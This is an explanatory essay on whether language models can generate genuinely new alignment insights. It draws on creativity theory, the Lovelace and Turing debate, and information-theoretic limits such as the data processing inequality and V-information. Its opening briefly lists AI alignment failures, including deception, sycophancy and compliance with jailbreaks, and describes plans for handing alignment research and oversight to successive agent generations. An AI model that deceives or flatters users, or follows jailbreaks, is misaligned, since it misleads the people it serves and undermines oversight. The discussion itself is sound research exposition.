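# Can language models produce new alignment insights, or only recombine their inputs?

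## What would count as a new insight from a language model?

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. To write, it picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers train the model by adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large collection of text and other data, called the training corpus. They then refine it for particular purposes, for instance by rewarding answers that pass a test. This refinement is called post-training, and improvements increasingly come from it, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report. Using the finished model is called inference. During inference the weights usually stay fixed, and the model produces output, sometimes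 after many pages of intermediate reasoning, and sometimes as an "agent" that can also run programs and read what they return.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) lists failures that this research is meant to prevent, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions).

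AI laboratories would like models to do much of the alignment research themselves, because they expect to build systems that outperform people at many intellectual tasks and want the work on controlling those systems to keep pace. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises a typical plan for doing this. Agents begin with empirical work such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. Each generation of agents then helps gather evidence that the next is safe, and people hand over the main responsibility once agents do better than humans at every relevant task. Proponents hope that each generation will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can do the research it requires. An agent that could only repeat what human researchers had already written would speed up the early stages of this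 plan but could not carry out the later ones.

### Information, measured in bits

The view that models can only rearrange their inputs has a mathematical version, which uses two quantities from information theory. Entropy is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the value of a random quantity. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right.

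Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Suppose that a person tosses a fair coin out of sight and a witness reports the outcome, correctly nine times in ten. Before the report the listener's uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards it is 0.47 bits, so the report carries about 0.53 bits about the coin. A second witness, just as reliable, who looked at the coin independently would bring the total to about 0.74 bits. A second witness who had only talked to the first would add nothing, however long the two had talked, and the data processing inequality is the general form of that observation. The definition takes for granted a reasoner with unlimited computing power, who sees every consequence of the report at once.

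### Three grades of novelty

People who argue about whether models have "new ideas" often have different things in mind. It helps to separate three.

- A **new result** is a true statement or working method that nobody had before, whatever route led to it.
- A **new combination** joins known ideas in a way nobody had joined them.
- A **new concept** is an idea or construction that nobody could assemble from known ones in any obvious way.

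A finding can be both a new result and a new combination, and it can be a new result with hardly any idea behind it. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke gives the example of a random number generator connected to a program that tests for primes. They will eventually find a prime that hasn't been written down before, but nobody would say the generator had an insight.

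In alignment research, a measurement showing that a training method reduces sycophancy in a given model would be a new result. Using a statistical test from medicine to detect deceptive answers would be a new combination. Weak-to-strong generalisation, an example from Bowkis and colleagues, is closer to a new concept. It is the study of whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor and outperform it. They expect agents to improve scores on targets set by people in the early stages of automation, and to generate ideas like weak-to-strong generalisation only in the later stages.

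In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) made a similar classification based on how new ideas arise. Combinational creativity makes unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity finds out what is possible within a "conceptual space", an accepted style of thinking with its own rules. Transformational creativity changes those rules. In Boden's example, chemists who assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not consider a ring, so August Kekulé had to propose that benzene was a ring before aromatic chemistry could develop. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) turns the three types into operations for language models: change the source from which a solution takes its structure, change the candidate solution while keeping the rules, or change the rules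 that decide which solutions are admissible.

New combinations correspond to the first of Boden's types and new concepts to transformation. New results can come from any of the types, but usually come from exploration. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classifies move 37, a famous and unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo, as exploratory because the rules already allowed it. It classifies relativity and non-Euclidean geometry as transformational. Boden admitted that the line between exploration and transformation is not sharp. Any rule change, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before, so someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental. She also thought that original scientists spend the vast majority of their work on exploration. In her account, even Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring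 spaces that their rare moments of transformation had created. A test that accepted only transformation would therefore fail most working scientists.

Researchers now apply the typology directly to models. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) sorts prompting and training methods by the type of creativity they are expected to produce. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects that Boden built her categories around a human creator, who feels surprise at their own ideas and works slowly toward a transformation. A model may feel no surprise, and it produces ideas in bulk. This objection is strong if the question is whether a model is creative in the way a person is, but it matters less for deciding whether a model's idea is new and worth having.

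### New to whom?

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's idea is original, even though Shakespeare had it first. Boden calls an idea P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (historically creative) if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before.

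An insight from a language model can be new to the user, to the model, or to the world. When Goedecke asks a model for comments on an unpublished draft, the comments are bound to be new to him, since nobody else has read the draft. He calls this new in a trivial sense. Such comments can help a researcher a great deal without advancing the field. A model may also reason its way to a theorem that was absent from its training corpus but that a mathematician had proved and never published. That theorem is new to the model but not to the world. Only insights that are new to the world add to what alignment researchers collectively know, but insights that are new to the model are better evidence of what it can do next time.

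### From Lovelace to "stochastic parrots"

Doubt that machines can produce new ideas is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". It could do what people knew how to order it to do, and it could follow an analysis but not anticipate any new truth. She did expect it to help indirectly, because putting mathematics into a form the machine could handle would make people see the subject in new ways.

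Alan Turing (1950) answered Lovelace's objection in several ways in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He thought she had described the evidence available to her but had not shown that a machine must lack originality. To the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he replied by asking who could be certain that his own original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known principles. He considered it a better objection that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, but reported that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect.

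*What got lost in translation* calls this last step peculiar, since Lovelace had written about originating and Turing answered about surprising. The complaint is fair, because even an adding machine can surprise a careless person. But Turing's next point does not depend on surprise. He suggested that people deny machines can produce anything new because they assume that all the consequences of a fact come to mind as soon as the fact does. If that were true, there would be no merit in working out consequences. The assumption is false of every actual mind, but the definition of mutual information makes the same assumption about its ideal reasoner.

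Turing also compared minds to atomic piles. He wrote that an idea presented to most minds produces, on average, less than one idea in reply, like a neutron entering a pile too small to sustain a reaction. A few minds are "super-critical", and one idea can set off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made super-critical too, a question that bears on automated research, but he did not claim to have a convincing argument either way.

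The doubt returned in a new form with language models. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by statistics about how the forms combine and without reference to meaning. They reasoned that the training data contain only the form of language, and that a model has neither an intention to communicate nor a model of the world behind its words. They were writing about language understanding and the harm fluent text can do when readers read too much into it, not about scientific discovery. Even if their whole argument is correct, it leaves open whether a language model can produce a new insight, because the validity of a proof does not depend on whether its source meant anything by it.

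### Wyeth's claim and Demski's reply

The most quoted statement of the case against models as discoverers is a LessWrong post, *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, by the theoretical computer scientist Cole Wyeth (2025). He wrote that models had produced "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Wyeth rejected the label "stochastic parrots" and argued that models interpolate, match patterns and to some extent discover underlying rules. But he took the mismatch between their extensive knowledge and how little had come of it as a sign that they lacked some mental function, probably the ability to learn efficiently and continually. One commenter objected that almost no human has made an important discovery either, and Wyeth replied that no human has nearly as much knowledge as the models.

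Abram Demski, another researcher on the forum, replied with a second-hand story about a chemist who could not get one step of a synthesis to work and found no help online. A language model offered a plausible explanation for the failure and proposed a modified set-up, which worked. The advice seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed the model had picked it up somewhere, but he could not find it anywhere, even when he knew what to look for. Demski himself said this is weak evidence. It is an anecdote, and a failed search does not prove that the advice was missing from the training data, especially when, as Bender and colleagues had warned, developers gather datasets too large to document after the fact.

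Demski argued more generally that a model's predictions rest on a picture of the world "triangulated from diffuse information", which may hold facts that no document states. He cited experiments in which researchers further trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. When asked about the unnamed city, the model identified it as Paris without worked examples or written reasoning. Models trained only on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. Demski conceded that the set-up was artificial, because people already knew the answers. The experiments do show that a model can output a fact that appears in none of its new training documents and follows only from many of them taken together. They do not show a discovery, and the training data already contained the information needed, since enough distances to known cities fix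 a location.

Much of the discussion that followed was about how novel a result had to be to count. One participant pointed to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model wrote millions of programs as part of an evolutionary search. A few of the programs constructed a cap set (a set of points with no three in a line) in eight dimensions that was larger than any known before. This was a new result, but Wyeth wanted "conceptual knowledge production". He agreed that a proof of any open conjecture would qualify, provided that nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. He had also told a commenter that a true and reasonably novel mathematics or physics paper produced mainly by a model would completely change his mind. Models have since proved long-standing conjectures, so his claim is out of date.

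*We'll Be Arguing for Years*, a RAND commentary from June 2025, similarly distinguished computational discoveries from conceptual ones. Its author granted that AI had made great computational discoveries, such as AlphaFold's predicted protein structures, but he had found no conceptual discovery from a language model comparable to Kekulé's ring. He also doubted that experts would agree when one arrived. He observed that it is easy to get a correct new result by chaining a few known facts together, and that whether the result is interesting depends partly on taste and fashion.

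### How much of human science is recombination?

Goedecke describes the popular form of the objection, which is that a model predicts the next word from the words it has seen, so at best it can reshuffle ideas that people have already had. He answers that people also come up with new ideas by reshuffling old ones. Research on science itself provides large-scale evidence on this.

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) examined 17.9 million papers from all fields. For every pair of works a paper cited, they counted how often the two works' journals were cited together across all papers published that year. They then shuffled the citation links at random, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same, to see how often the two journals would be cited together by chance. Pairs that appeared more often than chance counted as conventional,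 and those that appeared less often counted as novel. They scored each paper on how conventional its typical pair was and on whether the most unusual tenth of its pairs included combinations rarer than chance. A "hit" was a paper in the top 5% by citations over eight years.

| Typical pairs in the paper | Hits per 100 papers, with unusual pairs | Hits per 100 papers, without unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
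| Highly conventional | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers contained mostly familiar material with a few unusual combinations. Such combinations appeared in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors and 36.1% of papers with a single author. Uzzi and colleagues give two earlier examples of new ideas presented alongside familiar ones. Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in reaching them, and Darwin opened the *Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds. *A New Method for Identifying Recombinations of Existing Knowledge* (Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, 2015) developed the approach further.

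The measure is rough because it uses pairs of journals as a proxy for pairs of ideas, citations reflect attention rather than truth, and even a paper that introduced a wholly new concept would have to cite something. The study therefore can't show that human science is only recombination. But it found that papers that include an unusual combination of existing work among conventional ones tend to be unusually successful, so recombination alone is a poor reason to dismiss a model's ideas.

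Taken loosely, the charge that models only recombine their inputs applies to everyone. Even a formal proof consists entirely of known rules applied to axioms and earlier lines. For the charge to work as a criticism, there has to be something that people can do and models cannot, and one possibility is choosing good combinations. Boden wrote in 2009 that a computer could join stored concepts endlessly, and that the difficulty lay in getting it to produce and prune the combinations so that many of them were valuable. She considered combination the hardest of her three types of creativity for AI, because no program had an adult's store of knowledge about the world. Training on a very large corpus has supplied much of that knowledge, so pruning is the remaining difficulty. A critic might instead mean that models search existing conceptual spaces and never change the rules, in which case they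 could help with the early stages of automated alignment research but not the later ones. Evidence could support or weaken either criticism. The information-theoretic version, that a model's output cannot contain more information about the world than its inputs did, relies on a theorem, so no list of impressive discoveries could refute it.

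## What does the data processing inequality rule out?

Suppose again that a witness reports a coin toss, and that a second person, who heard only the report, passes it on. The toss W, the report X and the retelling Y form a chain, W → X → Y, because Y depends on W only through X. In symbols, the joint probability factors as

p(w, x, y) = p(w) p(x|w) p(y|x).

The step from X to Y can be a fixed calculation, or it can involve chance. The data processing inequality is the theorem that, for every such chain,

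I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X).

In *Lecture 4* of a Duke University course on information theory, Xie interprets the data processing inequality to mean that clever manipulation of the data cannot improve an inference.

### The proof, and when processing loses nothing

The proof rests on the chain rule for mutual information, which lets us count the bits that X and Y together carry about W in either order:

I(W;X,Y) = I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y).

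The term I(W;Y|X) is what Y adds about W for someone who already knows X. In a chain it is zero, since a person who heard the original report learns nothing more about the toss from the retelling. That leaves

I(W;X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y).

Mutual information is never negative, so I(W;Y) cannot be larger than I(W;X).

The last equation also shows that the two sides are equal, and processing loses no information about W, when I(W;X|Y) = 0. This means that someone who knows Y would learn nothing more about W from X. Xie's example is a bent coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. The number of heads in a hundred tosses carries as much information about that chance as the full sequence does, because the order of the tosses is irrelevant. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. It can be far shorter than the data and still preserve everything relevant to a particular question.

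### One bit, copied and copied again

Let W be a fair bit, 0 or 1. X copies W with a 10% chance of a flip, and Y copies X with an independent 10% chance of a flip. Like the witness's report, X carries 0.53 bits about W. Y differs from W if exactly one of the two flips happens, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A bit with an 18% chance of being wrong leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty, so Y carries 0.32 bits about W. The 0.21 bits lost between X and Y are the term I(W;X|Y) from the proof. Further copying at the same error rate reduces the information toward zero.

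| Copy | Chance that it differs from W | Bits about W |
|---|---|---|
| First (X) | 10% | 0.53 |
| Second (Y) | 18% | 0.32 |
| Third | 24% | 0.20 |
| Tenth | 45% | 0.008 |

A program that receives only Y cannot recover the lost 0.21 bits, however long it runs. Its best guess about W will be right 82% of the time. A program that receives X does best by repeating X unchanged, and will be right 90% of the time.

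### Entropy and program length

Two related results concern the amount of information in an object itself, without reference to anything outside it. A deterministic function f cannot raise entropy:

H(f(X)) ≤ H(X).

The roll of a fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits, while whether the roll is even has an entropy of 1 bit. A function of the roll can merge outcomes, but it cannot split one outcome into several, because the same input always gives the same output.

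Entropy applies only to random quantities, so it can't be used to compare the information in a particular book with that in a particular page of zeros. Kolmogorov complexity can. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x and then halts. Cover and Thomas (2006), in the standard textbook *Elements of Information Theory*, describe it as a move from descriptions that are short on average to the shortest possible description of one object. A million digits of π have low complexity, since a short program can calculate them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because at most about one string in a thousand has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

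For Kolmogorov complexity the corresponding result is

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language and not on x. To see why, take the shortest program for x, attach the shortest program for f, and add a few instructions that pass the output of one to the other. The combined program outputs f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) can't be longer than that.

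In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a case that is awkward for both results. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. The rules of chess and the learning algorithm both fit into a short program, so the megabytes of weights it produced have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, apart from any random numbers used in training. Taken literally, this would mean that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues think that conclusion is clearly wrong, and they attribute it to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

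### The argument against models

On the forum Hacker News, rassibassi, in *Given the Data Processing Inequality, Can LLMs Produce Novel Knowledge?*, traced a chain from "universal knowledge" to the dataset, from the dataset to the trained weights, and from the weights to the output. The post writes its inequalities the wrong way round, but the argument is easy to repair. Let W be the state of the world, X the training corpus, θ the weights and Y the output. Facts about the world reach the corpus when people write them down or instruments record them. Training computes the weights from the corpus, and inference computes the output from the weights. Applying the theorem at each step of W → X → θ → Y gives

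I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;θ) ≤ I(W;X).

The output can't carry more information about the world than the corpus did. The derivation doesn't depend on the model's size or how it works. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) uses the theorem in the same way to derive an upper limit on reliability that no amount of data, computing power or clever architecture can raise. In a talk at Cambridge titled *Large Language Models, Model Collapse, and the Conservation of Information*, Montanez (2026) argued on partly information-theoretic grounds that language models are not "information-generating entities".

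A defender of models might answer that the corpus is only part of what goes in. People rate a model's answers during post-training, developers choose training methods that did well in earlier tests, and users write prompts. The sceptic can accept all this and count it as input. The blogger lydianottingham shows why the accounting has to be this thorough, using a supposed counterexample to the theorem by Pimentel and Cotterell. In it, a function subtracts the true mean of a distribution from each data point, and the results are more useful than the raw data to a reasoner who doesn't know the mean. But whoever wrote down the function had to know the mean already, so the information came in through the choice of function. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, build the allowance into the formula.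 For an unknown mechanism M, observations D and background information B, any output Y computed from D and B satisfies

I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;D,B).

Random sampling lets a model write things that appear nowhere in its inputs, but it does not raise the ceiling. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) treats training as a function of the data and a random quantity R, which covers every random choice the algorithm makes. If R has no connection with W, then I(W;X,R) = I(W;X), so the ceiling stays the same. In the copying example, appending the results of a thousand coin tosses to Y raises the entropy of the message by 1,000 bits, but the message still carries 0.32 bits about W. Computers usually use pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates from a short "seed". With these, even the entropy can grow by no more than the length of the seed.

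The argument in this form is sound. It also applies to a second model trained only on the first model's output, which is why the newsletter writer dblalock was puzzled that such training often helps.

### Facts that leave no trace in the data

A contingent fact is one that could have been otherwise and that reasoning alone cannot settle, such as the number of fish in a particular lake. If the inputs carry no information about a contingent fact, then I(W;X) = 0, and the model's answer is statistically independent of the truth. This applies to the result of an experiment that nobody has run, if existing data have no bearing on it, and to many facts about what people value. The model may still guess correctly. It could even list every possible answer, but nothing in the list would show which one is right.

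More often the inputs have some bearing on the question but do not settle it. Fano's inequality, which Xie's lecture derives with the help of the data processing inequality, turns the missing bits into a minimum error rate. If W has m possible values, any guess based on X is wrong with probability at least

(H(W|X) − 1) / log₂ m.

An experiment with 1,024 equally likely outcomes has 10 bits of uncertainty. If everything ever written about the subject supplies 4 of those bits, 6 remain, and the minimum error rate is (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5. Models of any size will then be wrong at least half the time on questions like this until somebody collects more data. Such gaps are common. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) observes that a training corpus is a finite snapshot while the set of facts about the world keeps growing, and that models are likely to produce falsehoods where facts are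 missing.

A model can still predict some events that happen after its training data ends. Old astronomical records, for example, carry a great deal of information about next year's eclipses. Whether a model can predict a result depends on how much the existing data constrain it, and the result's date matters only insofar as it affects that.

In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) make the much broader claim that a language model cannot produce valid scientific data for any task that requires extrapolation beyond the range of its training data, causal reasoning absent from the correlations it has learned, or information from after its training. To test this, they measured voltage and current in a short circuit fitted with diodes, then had a model write scripts to generate the same kind of data, once from basic circuit values and once from the full experimental procedure.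 The generated data obeyed Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is rounding error, whereas the real measurements were off by about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms because sensors are noisy. When given the full procedure, the model also placed every reading below 0.3 volts, where the diodes have little effect.

These simulations are bad, but the data processing inequality doesn't require them to be. Textbooks cover the physics of diodes, and adding separate noise to each simulated sensor takes a few lines of code. The inequality sets a much narrower limit, which is that a model can't reproduce the particular random errors in Kimuya and colleagues' readings.

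### New observations

The ceiling applies to a fixed set of inputs. If the model receives a new observation E, which comes from the world by a route that does not pass through X, the chain W → X → Y no longer describes the situation. The chain rule gives the new ceiling:

I(W;X,E) = I(W;X) + I(W;E|X).

In the copying example, a second copy taken directly from W raises the total to 0.74 bits, just as a second independent witness did. An exact reading of W raises it to 1 bit, which is all the information W contains.

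Rassibassi's version of the argument excludes this possibility by assuming that whatever people feed into the trained model adds no information. That might be close to true for a model that only answers from memory, but it is false for a model whose prompt contains unpublished laboratory results, or for an agent that reads an instrument. Li and colleagues apply the same formula to training, where E is an outside signal such as feedback from an environment, and Majumdar applies it to the use of a trained model. One of Majumdar's examples is medical diagnosis, where the ceiling is low if the model is given only a list of symptoms and rises as doctors order more tests.

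E raises the bound only by the information it adds to X. Majumdar also mentions calculators among the tools that give a model context, but a calculator's answer to a sum adds no information in Shannon's sense, because the sum already determines the answer. A calculator helps because the model is bad at arithmetic, which is a limit on computation.

A new observation can also make old data informative. Xie gives an example with two independent coin tosses, W and X. Knowing X doesn't help you guess W. Let E be the total number of heads. E alone gives half a bit of information about W, because a total of zero or two reveals W but a total of one does not. E and X together determine W completely, because subtracting X from the total gives W. X therefore adds half a bit once E is known, although it gives no information about W by itself. Similarly, a corpus with no information about a new phenomenon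 may let a model learn far more from a single measurement than someone without that background could.

Unlike a model that can only reread its corpus, an agent that can choose its own experiments can therefore keep getting new information. Each result is a new E, which the agent can use to decide what to measure next. The inequality still holds at every step if the results so far are counted among the inputs, but it sets no fixed limit on what the agent can eventually learn.

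### Theorems have no entropy

The argument fails for mathematics for a different reason. The trillionth decimal digit of π follows from the definition of π. A person who hasn't calculated it may consider all ten digits equally likely, but the reasoner in Shannon's theory has unlimited computing power and assigns the correct digit a probability of 1. The digit therefore has zero entropy and zero mutual information with anything else. The same is true of whether a given statement follows from given axioms. If W is such a mathematical fact, the data processing inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0, which is true but doesn't rule out finding a proof.

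Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, a proof also adds no information to the statement it proves, beyond a constant. A short program can list all possible proofs in order of length, check each one, and stop when it reaches a proof of the desired statement. If a proof exists, the first one on the list has a complexity no greater than that of the statement plus a constant, even if the proof is thousands of pages long. The program would take an absurdly long time to find it, but these measures don't include computing time. Majumdar's ceiling is likewise 1, the maximum, for formal proofs and for code with a complete specification, because the problem already determines which answers are right.

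Zenil and colleagues use an example to distinguish the information that evidence contains from the information someone has extracted from it. In a version with round numbers, one of 1,024 boxes in a row contains a ball. The contents of the boxes determine the ball's position, so they carry 10 bits of information about it before anyone opens a box. Someone who has opened half the boxes has 5.5 of those bits on average, and someone who has opened them all has 10. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the inequality can't be used to predict which of two methods will discover more from the same evidence, because it sets the same upper limit for both. V-information is one attempt to measure how much a reasoner with limited resources can extract.

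A model that adds no new information about the world may still produce new insights. Rassibassi inferred that a model should be unable to produce knowledge beyond what is "contained in" its dataset. This doesn't follow if "contained in" covers only what somebody has written down, because mutual information also counts everything the data imply. If the phrase covers those implications too, the inference is valid but still allows new insights, because nobody has worked out all the implications of the scientific literature. In a reply under the post, a user called kdmytro similarly argues that patterns in the facts are part of the information in the dataset, so a model can state new facts that fit those patterns without violating the theorem.

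Some experiments resemble mathematics in that their results follow almost entirely from information the researcher already has. For example, alignment researchers often train a small model in a particular way and measure how its behaviour changes. The code, data, starting weights and random seed together determine the outcome, apart from small irregularities in the hardware. For an ideal reasoner who had all of these, the result would have no entropy before anyone ran the experiment. Real researchers, human or artificial, have to run it to find out, but with these ingredients and enough computing power, they need no further facts about the world.

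### The same bound for people

The theorem applies to people as well as language models. A person's brain receives information about the world through the senses, as a model's weights receive it through the corpus, so the chain runs from the world to observations, to brain states, to what the person writes. *Information mechanics* (2026) derives the bound for any observer of this kind, whose internal states can redistribute information about external causes but cannot create it.

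Kekulé used evidence that chemists already had when he proposed that benzene was a ring. His proposal contained no more information about benzene, in Shannon's sense, than that evidence did, but it was a major conceptual advance in chemistry. Theoretical physicists and mathematicians also develop new ideas without collecting new data. If the inequality ruled out new ideas from language models, it would rule them out for these people too.

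People usually have richer inputs than a language model. They can see, handle things and ask questions, and a chemist can test a hunch in the lab. These advantages come from access to more observations, which developers can also give a model by connecting it to instruments or letting it run experiments. People may also be better than models at drawing conclusions from the evidence they have, but that would be a difference in how well they compute, which the data processing inequality does not cover.

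## Can computation make information usable that was not usable before?

Mutual information does not account for how well a reasoner computes. Philosophers encountered the same problem when they asked how anyone can learn something by deduction if the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion.

### The scandal of deduction

The puzzle arises from a natural way to measure the information in a sentence, which *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) sets out. A sentence is informative to the extent that it rules out possibilities, so a sentence P with probability Pr(P) carries −log₂ Pr(P) bits. A logical truth rules out nothing, so it has probability 1 and carries 0 bits. A conclusion Q follows from a premise P exactly when "if P, then Q" is a logical truth, so on this measure the step from P to Q adds no information, however long the proof is.

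Carl Hempel accepted this result in 1945. He held that the Pythagorean theorem asserts nothing objectively new beyond the postulates of geometry, although it may be psychologically new to someone who had not noticed that it follows from them. Michael Dummett replied that mathematics would then be merely a matter of getting things down on paper, which he called nonsense. In 1973 the logician Jaakko Hintikka named the problem the scandal of deduction, because C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy and Hintikka found this one equally disquieting. Deduction must give new information in some sense, he wrote, "for what point would there otherwise be to logic and mathematics?"

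Hintikka's solution was to distinguish surface information from depth information. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, he explains that a sentence can exclude possibilities that still appear open until logical inference eliminates them. Surface information counts these possibilities as open, while depth information leaves them out. Deduction therefore increases surface information but not depth information. Depth information is what a sentence gives a reasoner who sees all its consequences at once, like the reasoner in Shannon's theory.

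The main objection is that Hintikka's solution covers too few deductions. In his system, surface information grows only when a proof introduces new individuals, roughly as a geometer adds an extra point to a diagram. Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", has no individuals, so all its deductions count as uninformative. Hintikka could reply that a mechanical procedure settles every propositional question by checking each combination of true and false for the basic sentences. But 100 basic sentences have about 10³⁰ combinations. D'Agostino and Floridi see no reason to call such deductions trivial, and they cite Stephen Cook's 1971 proof that settling propositional questions is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large class of notoriously difficult problems.

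Factoring illustrates the objection, because a factoring problem can be written as a propositional puzzle. The number 2021 is 43 × 47, and each factor has six binary digits, so twelve basic sentences of the form "this digit is 1" describe any candidate pair. The rules of multiplication determine which of the 4,096 combinations is right. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), published in September, gives the two prime factors of a 270-digit number. The same puzzle for that number has 896 basic sentences and about 10²⁷⁰ combinations, yet in Hintikka's system solving it would provide no information.

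D'Agostino and Floridi propose grading deductions by difficulty. Suppose someone knows that a key is in the drawer or the coat, and that both the drawer and the coat are in the bedroom. To conclude that the key is in the bedroom, they must assume first that it is in the drawer and then that it is in the coat, without knowing either. D'Agostino and Floridi call these temporary assumptions "virtual information". Each limit on how deeply a proof may nest them defines a logic, and these logics approach full propositional logic as the limit rises. A program can check whether an inference is valid in any one of these logics in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length), but the time needed grows with the limit.

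### V-information

A language model mostly predicts from data and seldom works in a formal logic, so a measure of the information it can use has to cover prediction. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) provide such a measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* by including the reasoner's limits in the definition.

They start with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that a reasoner is able to use. A predictor f receives either an observation x or a blank, written ∅, and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the value that turned out to be correct. The predictive V-entropy is the lowest average penalty that the family can achieve, either without the observation or with it:

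H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

Here E means the average over cases, and inf means the lowest value that the family reaches or approaches. V-information is the improvement that the observation brings:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Xu and colleagues require that predictors always be able to ignore the observation, which ensures that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the best one outputs the true probabilities, and V-information equals mutual information.

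To see what a restriction does, suppose we draw two different primes at random from the 21 between 10 and 100, and call their product X and the smaller prime Y. Y has an entropy of 4.08 bits. Each product has only one prime factorisation, so X determines Y, and the mutual information between them is also 4.08 bits.

Now let V contain only predictors that use the last digit of the number they receive. The product 2021 ends in 1, as do 50 of the 210 possible products. Three of those 50 have 43 as their smaller prime, so the best predictor in V gives 43 a probability of 6%, barely more than the 5% it would give with no observation. Suppose someone factors the product first and passes on only the smaller prime. The best predictor in V now receives 43, uses its last digit, and gives 43 a probability of 18%. Averaged over all products, the results are as follows.

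| What the predictors can use | Usable bits about the smaller prime |
|---|---|
| Last digit of the product | 0.06 |
| Last digit of the smaller prime, after factoring | 1.99 |
| Both digits of the smaller prime, after factoring | 4.08 |
| The whole product, with unlimited computing power | 4.08 |

With large primes, the restriction no longer has to be artificial. The smaller of two random 135-digit primes has more than 400 bits of entropy. As far as anyone knows, a program that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer can get only a few of those bits from the product, for example from the fact that the smaller prime can't exceed the product's square root. Once somebody has computed the factors, a program can get all of the bits by reading them. How much information is usable also depends on the hardware. Shor's algorithm factors in polynomial time but, as Newsroom America's *MIT Technology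 Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) notes, it requires a quantum computer that nobody has built.

V-information also depends on direction, whereas mutual information is the same both ways. A pair of primes and their product determine each other, so each carries full mutual information about the other. A patient person could multiply two 135-digit primes by hand, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. Xu and colleagues note that modern cryptography relies on functions like this, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

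Their main example of processing that helps is decrypting a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used system that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Someone with unlimited computing power could identify the message's subject as well from the encrypted version as from the plain text, but a program that classifies ordinary text can barely do so until someone decrypts the message.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, but the theorem still holds because it concerns a different quantity. Applying a processing step t beforehand cannot raise V-information if V already contains every predictor that applies t and then predicts. Processing helps only when V lacks some of those predictors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) finds the same dependence on the choice of predictors when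 comparing the internal representations of neural networks. Two representations can count as different under a limited predictor and identical under a more flexible one.

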